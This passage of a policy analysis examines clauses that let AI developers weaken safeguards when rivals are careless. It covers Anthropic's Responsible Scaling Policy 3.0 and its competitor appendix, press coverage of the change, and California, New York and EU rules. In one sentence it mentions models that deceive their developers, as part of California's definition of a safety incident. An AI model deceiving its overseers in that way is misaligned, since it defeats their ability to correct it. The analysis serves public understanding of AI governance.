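The evaluators say that the February 2025 version of Google's framework contained no such provision. That is true of its release criteria, but they overlook the sentence that made Google's adoption of the whole framework depend on other organisations.

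The two highest-scoring companies both had explicit clauses. Their scores cannot show whether the clauses do much damage, because the evaluators rewarded companies for having detailed commitments and did not judge how well those commitments would work.

Two of the evaluation's other results matter more for the worked example. No company says how probable a severe harm it would accept, so there is no published limit to compare with the example's 0.15 or 0.75 points. OpenAI and Anthropic also scored zero for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models. That score is slightly harsh on OpenAI, whose advisory group reviews other companies' dangerous models before a release. But it is awkward for both companies, because their safeguards may depend on how dangerous the outside world has become.

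The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine companies. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. No other company scored above a D. Each grade combines four indicators, so readers cannot tell how much a competitor-conditional clause lowered a company's grade, if at all.

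The institute also concluded that even the leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments. A race to the bottom would produce such a retreat, but so would other causes. The December 2025 evaluators point out that a company may change its policy because it has learned that the original commitments were badly designed, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether this is why when the company gives no reasons.

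Williams and colleagues came closest to assessing the clauses themselves, but they did not rate them. They concluded that nobody should accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

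## Anthropic's February 2026 policy and the attention it received

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had weaker ones. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise and published in its place a list of things it expects to do whatever its rivals do, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of promises that depend on how advanced and careful its competitors are.

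The press covered this change much more prominently than it had covered OpenAI's clause ten months earlier. But most reporters wrote about the promise Anthropic had dropped, and few described the conditions in the appendix.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers four dangerous capabilities. For each, it describes what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends that every developer do. The plans and recommendations are similar for dangers that Anthropic already has to manage, but differ widely for more extreme ones.

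Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones for models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The current protections include filters on dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic also expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. This gives it a minimum that does not fall when a rival's safeguards do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not set such a minimum in their clauses.

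For weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even against well-funded groups, probably with security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

The gap is widest for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks every developer of such a system should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's chief executive could not get around its internal controls. Anthropic itself mainly plans to do security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, improve testing and get outside review. It wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this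 advanced.

Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company will publicly grade itself. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk.

The closest equivalent to OpenAI's clause is in the rules for Risk Reports. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because its models add little to that risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee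 in charge of the policy, can approve it.

Anthropic has accepted a stricter procedure than OpenAI, whose advisory group can take rivals' models into account under section 4.2 of its framework without announcing it. But section 4.3 requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and to find that overall risk has not meaningfully increased, and Anthropic does not have to do either.

### The promises in Appendix A

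Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", describes three scenarios.

In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

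In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can do so.

In the third scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a single safeguard significantly better than its own, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost or effort. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

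| Rivals' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly behind | To delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or its lead is gone |
| Level or ahead, all with strong safety arguments | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| Level or ahead, at least one without a strong safety argument | No delay |
| Too uncertain to tell | To use its best judgement |

Version 3.0 defined "highly capable" narrowly, as able to dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic would judge this by whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model that only helped novices make a pathogen would not meet that definition, so the first two promises would not apply to it.

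The first promise also weakens the longer Anthropic pauses. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of its rivals and needs a year to make a new model safe. If it pauses and they don't, it will lose its lead before the work is finished, and it may resume once it decides the lead is no longer significant. Anthropic does not say how many months' lead it considers significant. The promise could still give it useful time to work on safeguards, but cannot guarantee that they will be ready.

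The second promise depends on the least careful competitor. If five developers have excellent safeguards and a sixth has poor ones, Anthropic does not have to match the five. If the five differed, matching them could mean matching the best, the worst or the average, and Anthropic does not specify which.

Under this appendix, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it may continue if it cannot get that evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Under section 4.3, by contrast, OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes any safeguards, so they stay in place if it cannot find out.

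Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends this choice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do. If Anthropic promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its rivals, it might have to make a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He presents the appendix mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks that both its upsides and downsides are "pretty low".

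Only one part of the policy commits Anthropic to delaying anything because of where its rivals stand. The appendix does not say who would decide that a lead had ended, although the Responsible Scaling Officer generally interprets the policy. Anthropic will commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers will check whether it followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

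### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three scenarios. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April 2, stated explicitly that the company may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic said that this had always been true and that readers had found the original wording unclear. In version 3.4, from July 8, Anthropic said that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover, which is reassuring about its attitude but adds no obligation.

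The more important changes were to the definition of "highly capable", because it determines when the first two promises begin. By July, a model could meet it in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress was running at double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause.

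In July Anthropic added that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would look normal, and the first two promises would not take effect unless the models could also replace the whole research staff. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of a rapid feedback loop, which a steady trend does not show. But a company could have a very powerful model even while progress is steady or slowing.

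Other revisions were stricter, or at least clearer. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. The test is now whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of scarce experts, compared with a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's later release cannot make Anthropic's model look less dangerous on this test.

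Anthropic also reduced the number of employees who see its full Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would receive the unredacted reports. Since July, the company has had to give the full text to at least 200 employees, while the rest of that group receives a lightly redacted version. If Anthropic relied on a comparison with rivals and considered that comparison highly sensitive, fewer employees could check it.

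### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had hoped its capability thresholds would help build agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, but that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous.

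Anthropic had also hoped for help from governments, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

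Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a reprint of CNN's report. He said the company did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That remark made the problem sound more immediate than the policy does. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rules in advance because it thought the situation likely.

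Karnofsky published his post on the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum the same day. He describes it as his own view, and his reasons for the change differ somewhat from Anthropic's. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by a leader as an opportunity. He saw the change mainly as a way to correct design flaws, and he had been pushing for it since February 2025.

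Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is about testing. Under the old policy, if testers declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were less capable than that, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but a safety rule that discourages a company from recognising danger is seriously flawed.

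The new policy relieves that pressure but gives Anthropic a different incentive. If Anthropic wants to release a highly capable model before it can argue that the risk is contained, it benefits from concluding that its lead is small or that a competitor is careless. Outsiders would find these conclusions at least as hard to check as a test result.

### Whether the old promise was conditional

Karnofsky believes the old promise was always open to revision, and he shows that the idea of an exception is as old as the policies themselves. He quotes METR's 2023 introduction to them, which suggested that a careful company might continue development if the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

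In version 3.0, however, Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That contradicts the company's own footnote of October 2024 and is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's account, published the same day as version 3.0. Outsiders can hardly be blamed for remembering the old promise as unconditional when the company itself described it that way.

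Some outsiders were angry. One LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and never that it applied only if competitors adopted something similar. He argued that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly in the policy if it had meant one. The 2024 footnote did include one, but Anthropic left it out of its summary of the changes, so his complaint still fairly describes what most readers would have understood.

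Karnofsky accepted that such complaints probably had some truth to them but was surprised that so few people specified who had promised what. Another commenter thought readers were overlooking a conflict of interest, because both Anthropic's CEO and Karnofsky, through his marriage, stood to gain a great deal from the company's expected stock market listing. That conflict is a reason to check Karnofsky's arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

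thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In a second post under the same title, he concludes that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. He then assesses the new policy on its merits, and explains that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording, but that the main principle of this one is flexibility. In 2025, by contrast, he had examined the wording of OpenAI's clause closely. A company that keeps changing its promises gives even attentive readers less reason to study them.

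GovAI was more sympathetic. Its researchers thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, although both rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable.

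These judgements are compatible, since Anthropic may have been right to replace a promise it did not expect to keep and still wrong to let people rely on it for two and a half years. GovAI's concern about imitation matters most for the rest of the industry, because a company that copied only the split between its own plans and its recommendations would gain Anthropic's freedom without its reporting duties.

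### What reporters wrote

TIME reported the story first. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) records that the magazine published its exclusive at 3 p.m. Eastern time on February 24 and credited the news to company officials in its opening. CNN, Futurism and others then repeated Kaplan's remark about competitors, so one interview shaped much of the coverage.

TIME's readers did learn that Anthropic might still delay development. Slashdot's summary of the article, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), gives two conditions for a delay: Anthropic considers itself the leader in the race, and it believes the catastrophic risks are significant. The first condition is roughly right. The second makes the promise sound weaker than it is, because under the appendix, if Anthropic is leading, it must delay unless it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, even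 if it does not believe the risk is significant. The summary also makes the promise sound broader than it is, because it omits the requirement that the model be highly capable.

Bloomberg also noticed the condition. Its report, reprinted by The Star as *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), says in the second paragraph that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The report attributes this to the company's blog post, but Anthropic did not mention the appendix or a significant lead in that post. In April 2025, reporters had made the opposite mistake by attributing the wording of OpenAI's blog post to the company's framework.

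Bloomberg described the first scenario accurately but the second incompletely. In the second, Anthropic would delay even without a lead if all its serious competitors were careful. CNN didn't mention the appendix. It reported the distinction between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, but described the whole framework as nonbinding. Anthropic had used that word only for the Roadmap's goals, and it still presented the Risk Reports and several governance rules as commitments.

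Other outlets focused on the pledge Anthropic had dropped. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would previously have stopped training a dangerous model unless it could be certain the model was safe. This overstates the pledge, since Anthropic had promised only that the risk would be acceptable. Semafor also credits a board member with a phrase about "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from Karnofsky's post, where he describes himself as an adviser who reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

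Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* came close to the central point when it described the new approach to safety as relative instead of a set of strict red lines. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quoted Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused. "Narrows" was also the most accurate verb in any of the headlines, because Anthropic had kept a promise to delay in two scenarios. Other headlines used "drops", "ditches" or "rolls back".

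Neither Bloomberg nor CNN mentioned the clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a year earlier. Bloomberg compared Anthropic with OpenAI, but its example was that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Semafor noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed similar doubts about whether one company could slow down alone, but did not mention his company's own clause.

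The nearest thing to a comparison appeared in a specialist newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which said that none of the three companies had a robust commitment against releasing AI that it judged highly dangerous. That is a fair summary, but it omits that all three had justified their flexibility by pointing to one another.

### Why this change got more attention than OpenAI's

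The number of outlets explains little of the difference. At least seven mentioned OpenAI's clause in April 2025, and at least ten covered Anthropic's change. A full archive search would raise both figures and show whether Business Insider, which put OpenAI's clause in a headline, also covered Anthropic's change.

The story's prominence changed much more. Only three of the seven outlets that covered OpenAI's clause clearly put it in the headline, compared with nine of the ten that covered Anthropic's policy change. Anthropic's change was also covered on television and in PC Gamer, a magazine about computer games.

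One likely reason is that a broken promise is easier to report than a new condition. Version 3.0 allows an unusually good test of this because it dropped the pledge and added the appendix in the same document. Reporters covered the dropped pledge widely but the appendix only occasionally. Anthropic's reputation and its other news cannot explain that difference, although its announcement left out the appendix, which probably contributed. Fortune had shown the same preference in its 2025 article on OpenAI.

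A broken promise alone does not explain the attention, however. Google DeepMind softened its own language on pausing in February 2025, and hardly anyone noticed. Google's change was smaller, the company did not advertise it, and it had less of a reputation for safety to lose. CNN called Anthropic's announcement surprising because the company had described itself as the AI company with a "soul", and Bloomberg introduced Anthropic as a business that had presented itself for years as the safer alternative. The same change at a company without that history would probably have received much less coverage.

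Anthropic also helped to publicise its decision. It gave TIME an interview with a senior executive, called the policy a comprehensive rewrite and explained at length why the old one had failed. OpenAI, by contrast, had played down its clause in its change log. Companies therefore risk worse headlines if they are open about weakening a safeguard, which gives them an unfortunate incentive to be discreet.

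Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon drew more attention to the policy. On the day Anthropic published it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to let the military use Claude more freely. If Anthropic refused, it could lose a $200 million contract and be declared a supply chain risk. CNN mentioned the dispute in its headline, as did the trade article *Anthropic softens safety rules to compete while risking blacklist to fight Pentagon*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* said it was hard not to connect the policy change to the dispute.

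The evidence that Pentagon pressure caused the rewrite is weak, although the timing made a link seem plausible. Hegseth objected to Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Version 3.0 did not relax either restriction, and the company's separate usage policy covers such matters. Karnofsky had also begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier. The pressure might have affected the publication date, but nothing in the coverage shows that it did.

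CNN wrote that it was not clear whether the change was connected to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. Engadget less cautiously presented it as coming "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". In SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, which introduces a CNN interview, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz attributes the shift to Anthropic's confidence in its product, not to military pressure. He was probably right that pressure was not the cause, but Anthropic gave a less flattering explanation than he did, saying that it did not expect to be able to meet its old standards alone.

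## What laws and regulators did about the clauses up to July 2026

California, New York and the European Union all completed rules on frontier safety policies after OpenAI published its clause in April 2025. None of these rules mentions lowering safeguards because of a rival, but they affect whether a developer may do so. California and New York mostly require a company to follow its own written policy, so a company with such a clause in its policy could probably lower its safeguards lawfully. The EU's code is harder to satisfy because a developer that signs it has to show that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

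OpenAI left its clause out of the document it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, so it can't use the clause to excuse a breach of that document. For the same reason, its promises to announce any reduction in safeguards and to stay stricter than the rival may not be legally binding.

### Direct responses and general rules

An official responds directly to a clause by naming or quoting it, for instance in a letter asking OpenAI how it would confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker. General rules on safety policies can also affect a clause, but only a direct response would show that an official had noticed it.

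OpenAI's clause did not prompt any of the three rules, because all of them were under way before April 15, 2025. California's bill dates from January 7 of that year, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws that reproduces the full text. New York's Senate bill dates from March 27. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comment until March 30. Lawmakers and drafters did not add a sentence about rivals, although they finished their work after the clause had made headlines and could have done so.

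Officials may have taken up the clauses in ways that don't appear in the legal texts. For example, a senator could have written to OpenAI, or a member of the British or European Parliament could have put a question to the government or the Commission. Finding out whether anyone did so between April 2025 and July 2026 would require searching letters, hearing transcripts, parliamentary questions and official reports in the United States, Britain and the EU.

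### California's SB 53

Suppose a large developer sells access to a model that gives novices real help with a known pathogen. It protects the model with refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. A rival then releases an equally capable model with hardly any protection. The developer invokes a competitor-conditional clause and drops its identity checks.

In California, the relevant law is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

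The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and the review of those safeguards before a release. But the state sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards of its own.

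If the company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

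What happens to the developer that drops its identity checks depends on what it had written beforehand:

- If its framework contains a clause and it meets the conditions, it is still following its framework, so the reduction is probably lawful.
- If its framework contains a clause but it ignores a condition, such as a duty to announce the change, it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty.
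- If its framework requires identity checks and contains no clause, it has to change the framework or break it. It may give the rival's behaviour as its justification, since the law sets no standard that a justification must meet.

This is an inference from the wording of the law, which does not address the point, and a court could disagree.

A clause could also make a reduction in safeguards less visible to the public. A developer that uses an existing clause has not changed its framework, so it probably does not have to publish a justification, whereas a developer without a clause would have to rewrite its framework and explain why. OpenAI's clause itself requires an announcement, but Google DeepMind's release criteria do not.

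The law also makes detailed clauses riskier for a company than vague ones. If OpenAI's clause were part of its California framework, the Attorney General could sue the company for letting its safeguards fall below the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 sentence named no trigger or minimum, so it would have given the Attorney General almost nothing to enforce. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably advise a developer to promise less.

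### What else California's law would reveal

Several other duties might reveal the reduction. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took under its framework. This would help if the developer dropped its identity checks when launching a new model, but less if the model was already on sale, because removing a check on customers does not obviously modify the model.

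A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If it knowingly and falsely claimed that its remaining safeguards were stronger than the rival's, it would break the law whatever its framework said. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers know little about one another's safeguards, so a developer could easily make this claim by honest mistake, and it would be hard to punish for doing so.

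Employees may be the best source of information. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. A covered employee who knew that the company had released a model because a rival's monitoring was weak could therefore tell the state if they had reasonable cause to think the company had broken the law.

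Officials may learn of some reductions in safeguards that the public never hears about. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The requirement is relevant to clauses like OpenAI's, which also cover a model's ability to speed up AI research.

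A developer would not have to report the reduction in safeguards as a "critical safety incident". That term covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase the danger. Deliberately removing a safeguard is none of these, so the state would receive an incident report only after one of them had occurred.

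### How California treats a rival's model as a baseline

The law does limit one form of the argument from marginal risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model).

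A developer can therefore argue that its chatbot only gives information already available in a textbook, but the argument fails if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. California in effect chose a pre-AI baseline for dangerous information, as Anthropic did in its first policy of 2023. Under this baseline, a company can't stop counting information as dangerous just because a rival releases a less safe model that provides it.

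However, the exclusion affects which risks count, but does not determine how strong the safeguards must be. A developer could describe in its framework a catastrophic risk that its model poses and still include a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards.

Rivals can also influence a framework less obviously, because a developer has to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers stopped checking their customers' identities, for example, those checks might no longer count as best practice. The gradual relaxation that Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic could cause this, though a single careless company could not.

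The legislature addressed the problem in general terms in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That fits poorly with the idea that one developer's care becomes pointless once another is careless. But a finding explains why lawmakers passed a law and does not itself oblige developers to do anything.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

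New York first passed a stricter law than California's, then replaced it with one similar to California's. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

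As originally written, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required appropriate safeguards to prevent that risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the model caused or materially enabled through a weapon of mass destruction or certain autonomous crimes.

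Under that version, the developer that dropped its identity checks could not have defended itself simply by pointing to its own policy. It would have had to show that the remaining risk was reasonable. It could have argued that the rival's model already gave attackers the same help, and a court might have accepted that argument because the law did not define "unreasonable".

The rules on responsibility would have made that argument harder. When a human attacker did the damage, the developer was responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor, the attack was a foreseeable result, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A company that had recently removed a working identity check would have struggled to argue that no such measure existed.

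Hochul objected to this version for a different reason. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a test based on "unreasonable" risk. But the replacement removed the only provision in either state under which a reduction in safeguards would have been judged by its danger instead of by the company's own rules.

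| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | Due 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |
| Main limit on a release | The developer's own framework | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The developer's own framework |
| Justification for changes | Within 30 days | Not required | Within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
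| Effect of a built-in clause | Probably makes the reduction lawful | No defence by itself | Probably makes the reduction lawful |

The stricter version may have been nominally in force for about a week, too short to matter in practice, because 90 days from December 19 ended shortly before Hochul signed the amendment. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the new fines as starting at that amount.

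For the developer in the example, New York's amended law works much like California's. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework, justify material changes within 30 days, and avoid misleading statements. The definition of catastrophic risk has the same exclusion for sources other than foundation models. But the law has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report violations. It also explicitly allows a developer to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, so a company could blame a careless rival.

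New York's most useful addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements where these would improve safety and transparency. It could, for example, require developers to notify the state whenever they use a competitor-conditional clause. California gave its agency no general power to write rules. From 2028, the New York office will report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the law.

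New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act late in 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced the unit on November 17, and that the new office had opened registration for large developers. A developer that invoked its clause in July 2026 would therefore have faced no risk of enforcement under the Act.

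Both state laws may also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and considers these two prime targets.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which adds Illinois to the states that have enacted such laws, makes a reasonable case that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That works well for firm commitments, but a developer can lower its safeguards without breaking a conditional one.

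### The EU's Code of Practice

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to comply, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign it still have to obey the Act.

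The final text of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how a developer must decide whether a risk is acceptable:

1. The developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also take account of other suitable measures.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the model's overall risk, and why this will keep both acceptable.
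3. It assesses the model and adds a safety margin, in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it.

The developer still chooses how much risk to accept. CSET considers it critical that the developer choose in advance so that it cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. This protection is incomplete because the developer may update its criteria later. It must then record how and why in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it.

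The developer that drops its identity checks would have to do much more under the Code than in California. The Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version, so dropping the checks would probably count as a deliberate change. If the change materially undermined the developer's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, the developer would have to repeat the full assessment and update its report on the model before the change reached the market. It would then have to explain in detail to the AI Office why the risk was still acceptable.

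The Code's final text does not make a rival's bad conduct a reason to accept a risk. A developer could not rely solely on a clause in its own policy, because it must also justify its criteria. But the Code still allows some arguments about rivals, since it lists market analysis, including the capabilities of other companies' models, among the ways to gather information about a risk. A developer could use such an analysis to argue that few attackers would choose its model when a less protected one was available.

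The AI Office would be better placed to check that argument than anyone at the company, because it receives reports from all the signatories and could compare safeguards that the developers keep secret from one another. But it may not have enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and worried that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

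The Code also uses a different benchmark from the companies' clauses. Its signatories accept that they will often need to adopt at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice generally accepted among developers. OpenAI's clause instead compares the company with a careless rival, whose behaviour does not lower the state of the art.

Developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticises. The AI Office could therefore know that a company had lowered its safeguards because of a rival without the public knowing.

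### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a developer skip some of the work, such as an independent outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This resembles a competitor-conditional clause, but the developer still has to keep the model's risk acceptable, and a careless rival's model would hardly ever qualify as the reference.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this only for the developer's own models and for models on which the developer has all the necessary information, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks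 are unacceptable.

The rival's model in the example fails the last condition because of the same carelessness that would trigger a clause. If it is a closed model, the developer probably doesn't know enough about it either. The developer could instead use an earlier version of its own model as the reference, but the new version would have fewer safeguards than that one, and would qualify only if this did not materially increase the risk.

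The Code's security rules contain a closer equivalent to a competitor-conditional clause. They exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Another company's release can therefore end a developer's duty to protect its model's weights from theft. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing a model less capable than one available for free.

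This exemption is much narrower than the companies' clauses. It covers only the security rules, so the developer would have to keep whatever filters and monitoring made its model's risk acceptable. It also requires the downloadable model to be more capable than the developer's own, so a company with the most capable model could not use it. Google DeepMind's security exception, by contrast, can apply when a comparable model has weaker protection.

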